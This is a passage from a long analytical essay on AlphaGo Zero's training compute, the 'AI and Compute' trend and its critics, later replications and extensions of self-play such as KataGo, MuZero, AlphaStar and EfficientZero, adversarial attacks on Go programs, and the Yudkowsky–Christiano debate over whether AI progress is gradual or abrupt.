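AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and the finished program used four TPUs to choose its moves in a match. DeepMind almost certainly used thousands of TPUs to generate the games it learned from. Yudkowsky listed the three days and the four TPUs in the same sentence in 2017, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that four chips learned superhuman Go in three days. Some of the press made this mistake, including Tom's Hardware, whose article *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* said the newest versions "needed only four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for training".

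### Four chips to play, thousands to train

Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper lists the 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers used to adjust the network's weights, but not the machines that played the practice games. The paper's other figures allow an estimate if the average game lasted 211 moves, as a March 2018 blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, assumes. At 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million such games add up to about 414 million seconds of play, or 13 years on one machine. Finishing them in three days would take about 1,600 machines. If each had four TPUs, like the machine used in matches, the total was about 6,380 TPUs.

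AlphaZero's published hardware was on the same scale. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games and 64 newer ones to train its networks. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues add that DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero for 100 times as long, or about 33 days, and that they did not repeat that effort for AlphaZero.

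The three days of practice games took roughly 3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network needs roughly 17 billion operations to evaluate one position, and the program evaluated up to 1,600 positions for each of about a billion moves. Adjusting the network's weights to learn from these games added less than 1% to the total.

The 40-day run played about six times as many games as the three-day run, with a network twice as deep, so it took roughly twelve times as much computing, or 3 × 10^23 operations. Writers usually quote 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, so the total is 1.6 × 10^23 operations. That is far too much for the three-day run but about half the estimate for the 40-day run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo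 Zero as the first models above 10^23 operations, with over ten times as much computing as any earlier model.

The estimated cost depends on whether one uses Google's public prices or its own costs. The blog post puts the three-day run at about $3 million, based on the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU in 2018. Ryan Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), uses the same price and estimates $35 million for the final training run, which fits the 40-day run. He thinks Google's own costs were probably a tenth of that, and uses $10 million as a rough figure for the whole experiment, including earlier trial runs. As a check, he cites Hassabis's statement that the training hardware had cost as much as $35 million and was also used for other projects. None of these figures includes the salaries of the people who spent two years on the programs.

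### "AI and Compute" and its critics

In *AI and Compute* (2018), the AI laboratory OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics cards in under a week in 2012. Between the two systems, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

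OpenAI thought this trend could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. More compute also seemed to improve performance fairly predictably in many areas. OpenAI therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and it urged people to start working on safety and misuse at once.

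It also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the Transformer, a network design published in June 2017 that most language models now use. The run that OpenAI counted took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total.

Carey, writing for AI Impacts, inferred from the same trend that the growth would have to end. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year, but the price of a calculation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, that cost would reach $20 billion in about four years, and he thought a technology company could spend no more than that on one experiment. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. That would extend the trend by about another year and a half.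 Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years, so he estimated that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years in all.

He also asked what such runs might achieve before the money ran out, and used the computing needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years as a milestone. Estimates of that amount range from 200 petaflop/s-days to tens of trillions, with a median of about 7 million. The lowest is Moravec's, which Tegmark used to argue that hardware was no longer the obstacle to AGI. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much computing as Moravec's figure and could only play Go, so either that figure is much too low or DeepMind's method learned far less efficiently than a child does.

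Ben Garfinkel, in another guest post for AI Impacts, argued that the natural reading of OpenAI's figures was pessimistic. If compute had grown much faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less likely to last. He compared it with drug research, where companies spend more and more without finding new drugs any faster, and nobody treats the rising budgets as good news. He conceded that if AI becomes far more capable once compute passes some threshold, such as what the brain uses, fast growth would bring that jump forward by some years. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

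OpenAI's trend also ended on an unusual point, AlphaGo Zero. The two Go programs used over ten times as much compute as anything before them, so the trend line is probably steeper than the growth in the rest of the field. According to Epoch AI, language models took another two years to reach the same 10^23 operations, and no game-playing program has been trained on that scale since 2021.

The amount of computing used kept growing, but more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that used at least 10^25 operations, a threshold about 60 times AlphaGo Zero's total. Its table *Compute-intensive models* lists xAI's language model Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That is about 2,900 times AlphaGo Zero's total, or roughly a threefold increase each year. If computing had doubled every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's trend, Grok-3's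 total would have been about 60 million times AlphaGo Zero's. Grok-3's total is 5.4 million petaflop/s-days, close to the median estimate for a human childhood. Carey had calculated that the trend would pass that estimate by about 2022.

Carey and Garfinkel were therefore right that the pace of 2012–2017 could not last. Garfinkel also expected AI to be disappointing by the time the growth slowed, which is much harder to defend now that language models can do so much.

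### Training time and project time

The three-day training time depended on how many machines DeepMind used. With half as many, the same games would have taken about six days. DeepMind had also done a preliminary run, and Silver and colleagues used the network from it to tune the search settings. They tuned the settings again on the three-day network before starting the 40-day run.

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), Paul Christiano accepted that a machine learning system can go from useless to very impressive within days of training, but thought this had almost no bearing on how quickly AI would change the world. He thought AI's impact depended on how much better the new system was than the one its makers could have trained six months earlier. A slightly worse version is usually easier to build, so somebody will normally build it first. By the time a very powerful AI finishes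 its few days of training, people should already be living with one that is nearly as good.

DeepMind's ratings allow a rough version of this comparison. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 2,040 points above the first AlphaGo after two years, an average gain of about 510 points every six months. A program 510 points ahead of its opponent should win about 95% of its games. At the older rate of 200 points a year, a program would have scored only 64% against its predecessor from six months earlier. Even by Christiano's chosen measure, Go programs were improving about five times as fast as before, though ratings from games between related programs probably exaggerate this. But this was still far slower than the climb from random moves to superhuman play within the training run.

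His argument also assumes that somebody builds and uses the intermediate versions. DeepMind did build them for Go, though outsiders saw only the ones it chose to show. Comparing a program with its maker's previous version measures how fast the technology is moving, but judging whether one laboratory could have dominated requires comparing its program with what its rivals had.

### How strength rises with compute

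Andy Jones (2021) tested whether the AlphaZero method improves gradually or in leaps. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, he trained about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Hex is simple to program, and its difficulty can be adjusted by changing the board size. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and varied the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. All the training took the equivalent of about 500 hours on one consumer graphics card.

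He then took the best player that could be trained with each amount of compute. Below a certain amount, no player beat random play. Above it, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until play was perfect. This rate was the same on every board. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed to beat random play by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from the small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

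At this rate a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games out of three. Jones pointed out that the odds are the same when two players draw random numbers, the highest number wins, and one player draws twice as many. He wondered whether a Hex player might in effect draw strategies from a pool, with more compute giving it proportionally more draws, but he regarded the match as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

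Jones had not known whether he would see sudden spikes, which might have meant that a network had found some key insight. He saw none, though he warned that this could be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship in Connect Four and Pentago. All three games are much simpler than Go.

Performance can improve smoothly with compute and still jump over time. If Go had the same slope as Hex, a laboratory that used ten times as much compute as anyone before would gain 500 points at once, equal to two and a half years of the earlier trend in Go. Epoch AI's figures show that DeepMind's compute did jump by that much. Part of the break in the Go trend could therefore be due to DeepMind's rapid increase in compute.

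Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. This helps to explain how AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee with 4 TPUs against 48. Much of its strength came from computing done during training, although the better network design also contributed. The four chips are therefore a misleading measure of the computing the program needed, because they leave out the very large amount used in training.

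### How soon others caught up

DeepMind published its method but never released AlphaGo Zero, so others had to rebuild it. Volunteers began in late 2017 with Leela Zero, an open-source program led by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, and trained it for years on their own graphics cards. Facebook followed in May 2018 with ELF OpenGo. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) records that ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, reached a superhuman level and beat professional players.

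David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, did most of the work on the third replication, KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019), first published in February 2019 and revised in 2020, describes the program. In its main run, KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 GPUs and overtook ELF OpenGo. It won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, played under different time settings. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's compute and at most a tenth of Leela Zero's.

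| Program | Result published | Chips playing practice games | Total chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | October 2017 | about 6,380 TPUs (estimate) | about 52 years |
| AlphaZero, Go | December 2017 | 5,000 TPUs | about 41 years (Wu) |
| ELF OpenGo | May 2018 | 2,000 GPUs | about 74 years |
| KataGo | 2019, revised 2020 | about 27 GPUs | 1.4 years |

TPUs and GPUs differ in speed, so the last column allows only a rough comparison between them. Wu's figure for AlphaZero may also be too low. It corresponds to about three days on 5,000 TPUs, but DeepMind's *Science* paper gives 13 days of training for Go.

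KataGo needed less compute because it used less per game and learned more from each one. It still played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Learning to judge who is winning takes many games, because each game gives only one final result, but those games can be played quickly. Learning which moves to choose takes long searches. AlphaZero compromised between these two needs by searching equally long at every move. KataGo searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves, learned from those, and used shorter searches for the rest. It also started with a small, fast network and moved to larger ones as it improved.

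Wu also had the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, in addition to who would win. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, training could then correct its judgment of that corner specifically. He tested how much each technique helped by removing them one at a time in shorter runs.

| Technique | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 65% |
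| Letting the network take in the whole board at once | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 55% |
| Mixing long and short searches | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Forcing some searches of unlikely moves, then discarding the bad ones | 25% |

Multiplied together, these make training about nine times as efficient. Wu suspects that the true gain is larger because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. The two techniques that rely on knowledge of Go contribute a factor of about 2.6. KataGo still began with random moves and used no human games, but its success suggests that DeepMind had given up a good deal of efficiency to keep its method general.

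One of Wu's test runs did show a large jump in strength when he switched it to a bigger network. He thought the run had first trained badly on too little data, so the jump was probably a recovery from that.

Nobody outside DeepMind could play these programs against AlphaGo Zero, so it is unclear exactly when they caught up with it, but they kept improving. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found ways to make KataGo lose but still calls it the strongest Go program available to the public. The paper also notes that KataGo's latest networks had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the run that beat ELF OpenGo.

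DeepMind's lead over any public program of superhuman strength thus lasted about 16 months, from AlphaGo Master's online games in January 2017 to ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo came less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, which is how long a rich company took to copy a published method. The lead would probably have lasted longer if DeepMind had kept the method secret, but we can't infer from the replications how much longer.

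Yudkowsky had considered two explanations for DeepMind's lead, exclusive chips and unusual expertise. Facebook, Wu and the Leela Zero volunteers all used GPUs that anyone could buy, so exclusive chips were not necessary. Expertise is the better explanation, and others could learn most of it from a paper. Money also mattered for a while because most groups could not afford 2,000 GPUs, but within about three years of AlphaGo Zero one programmer had reduced the requirement to fewer than 30.

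The cost has continued to fall. In 2026, Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who had been rebuilding AlphaGo on a sabbatical, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. He partly credited language models, which can write much of the code.

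## Did self-play work beyond board games, and how reliable was its play?

Other groups could repeat DeepMind's results in Go, but this didn't show whether the method would work elsewhere. AlphaZero relied on known rules, a perfect simulator, full information and a clear winner. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried the method, or parts of it, in games that lacked at least one of these.

### What DeepMind had built in

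Brundage was one of two writers who had already doubted that success in Go would carry over. In 2016, he accepted that DeepMind's techniques were fairly general but pointed out that each program they produced was narrow, and he called this progress on "general approaches for building narrow systems". He thought a general system would also require transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned in one task to do another, and that this field had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. He also noted that David Silver and Aja Huang knew Go and Go programs well, and that this guided their choice of algorithm. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its Atari program to Go and got the same result.

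The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as depending on four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing the world, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting a network's weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of *a*, *r* and *k*. Besides the rules and a few facts about the board, its programmers gave it tree search and convolution, a network design that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board.

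Marcus considered the earlier Atari program closer to a blank slate, because it had no built-in rules or search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed, which is plausible, since AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search. He concluded that the Go programs showed the value of building in the right things. He thought the same machinery might be enough for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but saw no particular reason to expect it to solve other hard problems.

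The best reply to Marcus is that AlphaZero mastered three games with almost no changes. Engineers had to supply only new rules and a new description of the board and moves. In 2016 Brundage had said he would consider these methods more general if either self-play alone reached comparable strength or policy and value networks became superhuman in other games. DeepMind achieved both within two years. These results show that each new game took engineers little work, but Marcus was asking how different the new game could be, and three board games could not settle that.

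He did make a prediction that later work could test. He wrote that DeepMind would probably need more built-in machinery to handle both Atari and board games than it had used in its separate systems for each.

### MuZero: learning the rules

In MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the search. MuZero does without AlphaZero's simulator and learns to predict the consequences of each imagined move, using three functions that it trains together:

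- The representation function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

To look three moves ahead, the program applies the first function once, the second (the dynamics function) three times, and then the third. It never reconstructs the resulting board. In training, it feeds five consecutive moves from real play through the dynamics function and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The loss function is AlphaZero's with an extra term for rewards. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the whole board, so the network can ignore details that don't affect the outcome.

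MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' score, and it beat the best earlier program in 42 of them. Searching further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go.

Marcus's prediction was therefore about half right. MuZero used one algorithm for both board games and Atari games. It had more machinery than the Atari program, because it kept AlphaZero's tree search and added a learned model, but it was given less knowledge of each game than AlphaZero.

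MuZero still had to practise in the actual game, which provided the score. It used its learned model only to simulate possible moves. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: hidden information and real time

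Two other projects tackled popular video games with hidden information. In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army while seeing only what is near their own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that is also mostly hidden. Both games run in real time and require thousands of decisions per match.

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, kept neural networks and learning from games between programs, but dropped tree search. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, which makes it very hard to discover new strategies by chance. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it stops building them before it learns to use them well.

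To solve this, DeepMind went back to using human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded matches, which already put it above 84% of players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepMind sometimes rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games and always penalized it for straying from the style it had imitated. DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that without some prior knowledge there would have been "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

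Plain self-play had another problem, which DeepMind illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock will lose to a version that favours paper, which will lose to one that favours scissors, which will lose to rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program makes no progress. DeepMind therefore trained twelve programs together in a "league". It trained three main programs, one for each of the game's factions, to beat all the others. It trained the other nine, called "exploiters", to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole, so that the main programs could learn to correct them.

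After 44 days of training, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. This did not establish that it was better than the best professionals, as AlphaGo had been. One professional said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. AlphaStar also played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well it would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws.

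OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Like AlphaStar, it chose actions directly from its network without tree search. But people also shaped how it learned and played, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go, and the team found it important to reward more than the final result, so they used their knowledge of Dota to design extra rewards for things like collecting resources. They also wrote fixed rules for buying items and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters.

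Training took ten months, during which the engineers changed the program or its version of the game more than twenty times, each time continuing from the existing network. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days, partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once.

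### EfficientZero: two hours of Atari

The remaining obstacle was the amount of practice. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, point out that AlphaZero played 21 million training games. A professional who played five a day would need 11,500 years to match that. Their program, EfficientZero, kept MuZero's tree search and learned model but made three changes:

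- When the program imagines a move, its predicted hidden state has to match the one it computes from the real next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, where MuZero had only a reward, a value and move probabilities.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps and doesn't try to say exactly when each point will come. In the video game Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame.
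- It uses its current model to re-evaluate old experience, which a weaker version of the program produced.

EfficientZero learned Atari games from two hours of play each, without human examples, and reached a median of 109% of the human testers' score. DeepMind's original Atari program, DQN, had reached a median of 96% with 500 times as much data, though DQN's mean score was somewhat higher.

| Program | Kept from AlphaZero | What people added | Result |
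|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | self-play in board games, tree search | a way to learn the rules | matched AlphaZero; best results to date in Atari |
| AlphaStar | learning from games between programs | human replays, a league with exploiters | above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | self-play | hand-designed rewards, scripted purchases, a reduced game | beat the world champions |
| EfficientZero | tree search | three changes to MuZero | human-level median after two hours |

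The table weakens the claim that human knowledge is unnecessary. MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search, but when winning strategies were too hard to find by trial and error, engineers restored human knowledge through recorded games or extra rewards. All four projects also fit Brundage's description, since they used fairly general methods to produce programs that each played one game.

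### Did EfficientZero refute gradualism?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again in November 2021, this time about EfficientZero. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was a huge leap in what he considered the most important line of research towards AGI, and so falsified Christiano's view that AI progresses gradually. He wanted to measure the leap by how many frames the best earlier program would have needed to do as well.

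Nobody had that figure, but the writer Gwern estimated that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much data as EfficientZero. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger, but said that even a fourfold improvement in a year would not be shocking, because he guessed that the previous two years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements. He added that a small academic group's program, rather than MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little data. That program predicted the future in more detail but did no tree search, and EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with tree search.

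The comparison with DQN supports Christiano. DeepMind published DQN's results in 2015, and by late 2021 the data needed had fallen 500-fold, so data efficiency improved about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, a fourfold gain equals about a year and a half of progress, and a tenfold gain about two and a half years. The scores don't match exactly and the trend has only two points, but AlphaGo Zero's lead of roughly ten years was much larger than either.

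Christiano's main defence was that hardly anyone was working on this problem. He expected smooth progress where many people compete over something valuable, and learning Atari in two hours had almost no economic value. Yudkowsky replied that world-changing AI might come from a neglected area of research too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected the work leading to such AI to attract even more effort than language models did in 2021, and said that a major application built on a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. EfficientZero was not a major application, so it could not refute him, but it also could not show that the important research would be crowded.

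### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

All these results measured how well the programs did against opponents simply trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 preprint, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo against a program trained only to beat it.

The attacking program used AlphaZero's method, with the major difference that it played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could submit any position to the network, but they did not look at its weights. They started the attacker with a random network, matched it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

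Their first attacker won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

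The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole group. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Others used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the Chinese program FineArt. Nobody outside DeepMind could try it on AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo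 Zero probably had the same weakness, since so many similarly built programs do.

KataGo is still a strong player despite these defeats, and Yudkowsky's 2016 phrase "superhuman with bugs" describes it well. An Elo rating gives each player one number, which is assumed to predict results against everyone. The attacker's 97.3% score implies that it is about 620 points stronger than KataGo. Amateurs beat the attacker, so they should be stronger still, but KataGo easily beats professionals. No set of ratings can fit all three results. KataGo's rating describes its play against normal opponents, and people had used the program for about three years without finding the flaw. The estimates of how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend also rest on games against normal opponents, so they still stand. But the defeats show that a program far above human level on average can have weaknesses that a person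 could exploit.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker almost every time. But after the attacker was trained further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions a move.

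Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution might teach a network to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, which would fail for large rings. The team then trained new attackers against each defence.

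| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without defences | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo with practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the table ranks the defences only roughly. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The site also has a March 2024 game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand, though with KataGo's search reduced to a single position. Attackers did much better at lower settings that were still superhuman. One won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

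The vision transformer's losses show that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may never encounter such a ring or a proper attack on one, and so never learn to judge it. DeepMind had added exploiters to AlphaStar's league to address this kind of weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods using many different opponents might also work in Go.

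They also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing, so training against enough different attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is that finding the attacks takes far more: in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster method that doesn't require training an attacker first. It searches for situations that a program handles badly.

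## Have language models advanced by sudden jumps from a single laboratory?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start with human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves. In pretraining, a model receives part of a web page, book or computer program and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason, nearly all of it from text that people wrote.

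A laboratory building language models should find it harder to get far ahead, because its rivals can collect much the same text and buy the same chips. But DeepMind led in Go for over a year with no advantage except expertise and money, so answering the question requires data.

### Smooth errors and abrupt abilities

Pretraining tries to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 25%, the loss on that token is 1.39, and if p is 50%, it is 0.69. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

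loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. This trend was regular enough for OpenAI to predict the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

Individual abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems up to about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute, not far below what AlphaGo Zero used in its three-day run. Scores rose sharply for models trained with more compute than that.

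Smooth improvement can produce such a leap. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the model's chance of getting any one digit wrong. If errors in different digits are independent, the model's chance of getting the whole answer right is its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

| Training compute | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
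|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

Someone who counted only fully correct answers would see nothing for two rows and then a new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved steadily with model size.

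The scoring rule explains a lot, but probably not everything. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under smoother scoring rules. A rule without partial credit is also sometimes the right one, since a program with one wrong line may not run. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations well, which he considered almost worthless economically. Christiano thought GPT-3's bigger problem was that it was "still really dumb".

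An emergent ability would not by itself give a laboratory a lasting lead. If the ability appears at a certain level of loss, any rival that reaches that level gets it too. Wei and colleagues saw the same jump in arithmetic in Google's LaMDA, although that model needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3.

GPT-3 also shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a jump. The commenter who had checked Metaculus forecasts of AlphaGo found no clear break in the trend for prediction error with GPT-3. Forecasters on the site had even expected faster progress on one such measure in 2019 than occurred, though mostly because of a badly worded question. Yudkowsky asked whether any such measure captured the change in kind that many people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that it was a lot of progress, but that a 100-fold increase in spending is also large.

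### Innovation or industry?

Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of the trend, but he didn't expect AI in general to advance in the same way. He distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation starts with few people working on it and can improve in leaps because nobody has tried the obvious next steps. By the time it matters to the world, it has usually become an industry, in which many companies spend heavily and one more good idea adds only a little. Go programs were still at the innovation stage in 2015. Deep learning in 2021 looked to him like "an absolutely stereotypical industry", with new ideas increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size and big surprises getting rarer.

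Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane as a counterexample. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that aviation became an industry along the way. He accepted that nuclear weapons were the most abrupt case he knew of, but they came from a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending, after years of work and tens of billions of dollars.

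Yudkowsky also doubted that heavy investment guarantees smooth progress. Share prices were swinging that week over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, which he said he had been reading about for several weeks. If professional investors could react so late, he saw no reason to trust AI companies to find and fund every useful step in advance. This is a fair objection to assuming perfect foresight, but Christiano's argument requires only that several well-funded groups are trying similar things at the same time.

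Yudkowsky's main answer was that AGI would not behave like an industry. World output depends on long chains of production with many bottlenecks, so it grows smoothly, and he expected AI to affect it little until AI could bypass those chains. His example was inventing a self-replicating organism, such as an artificial bacterium. Someone with 95% of the necessary technology does not get 95% of the effect, or even 10%, because an incomplete organism can't reproduce.

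Christiano wished that this view would yield a prediction people could check before the world ended. Yudkowsky came closest to offering one when he said that better software would matter more and more, compared with hardware, as AGI approached, and that this should be visible beforehand. He guessed that doubling the hardware might bring AGI forward by about three months. Christiano thought a doubling was worth about a year of software progress.

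Data from before AGI can therefore count against Christiano's view, but even steady progress hardly counts against Yudkowsky's. This also means that a sudden jump in a particular product is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### How long each leader has lasted

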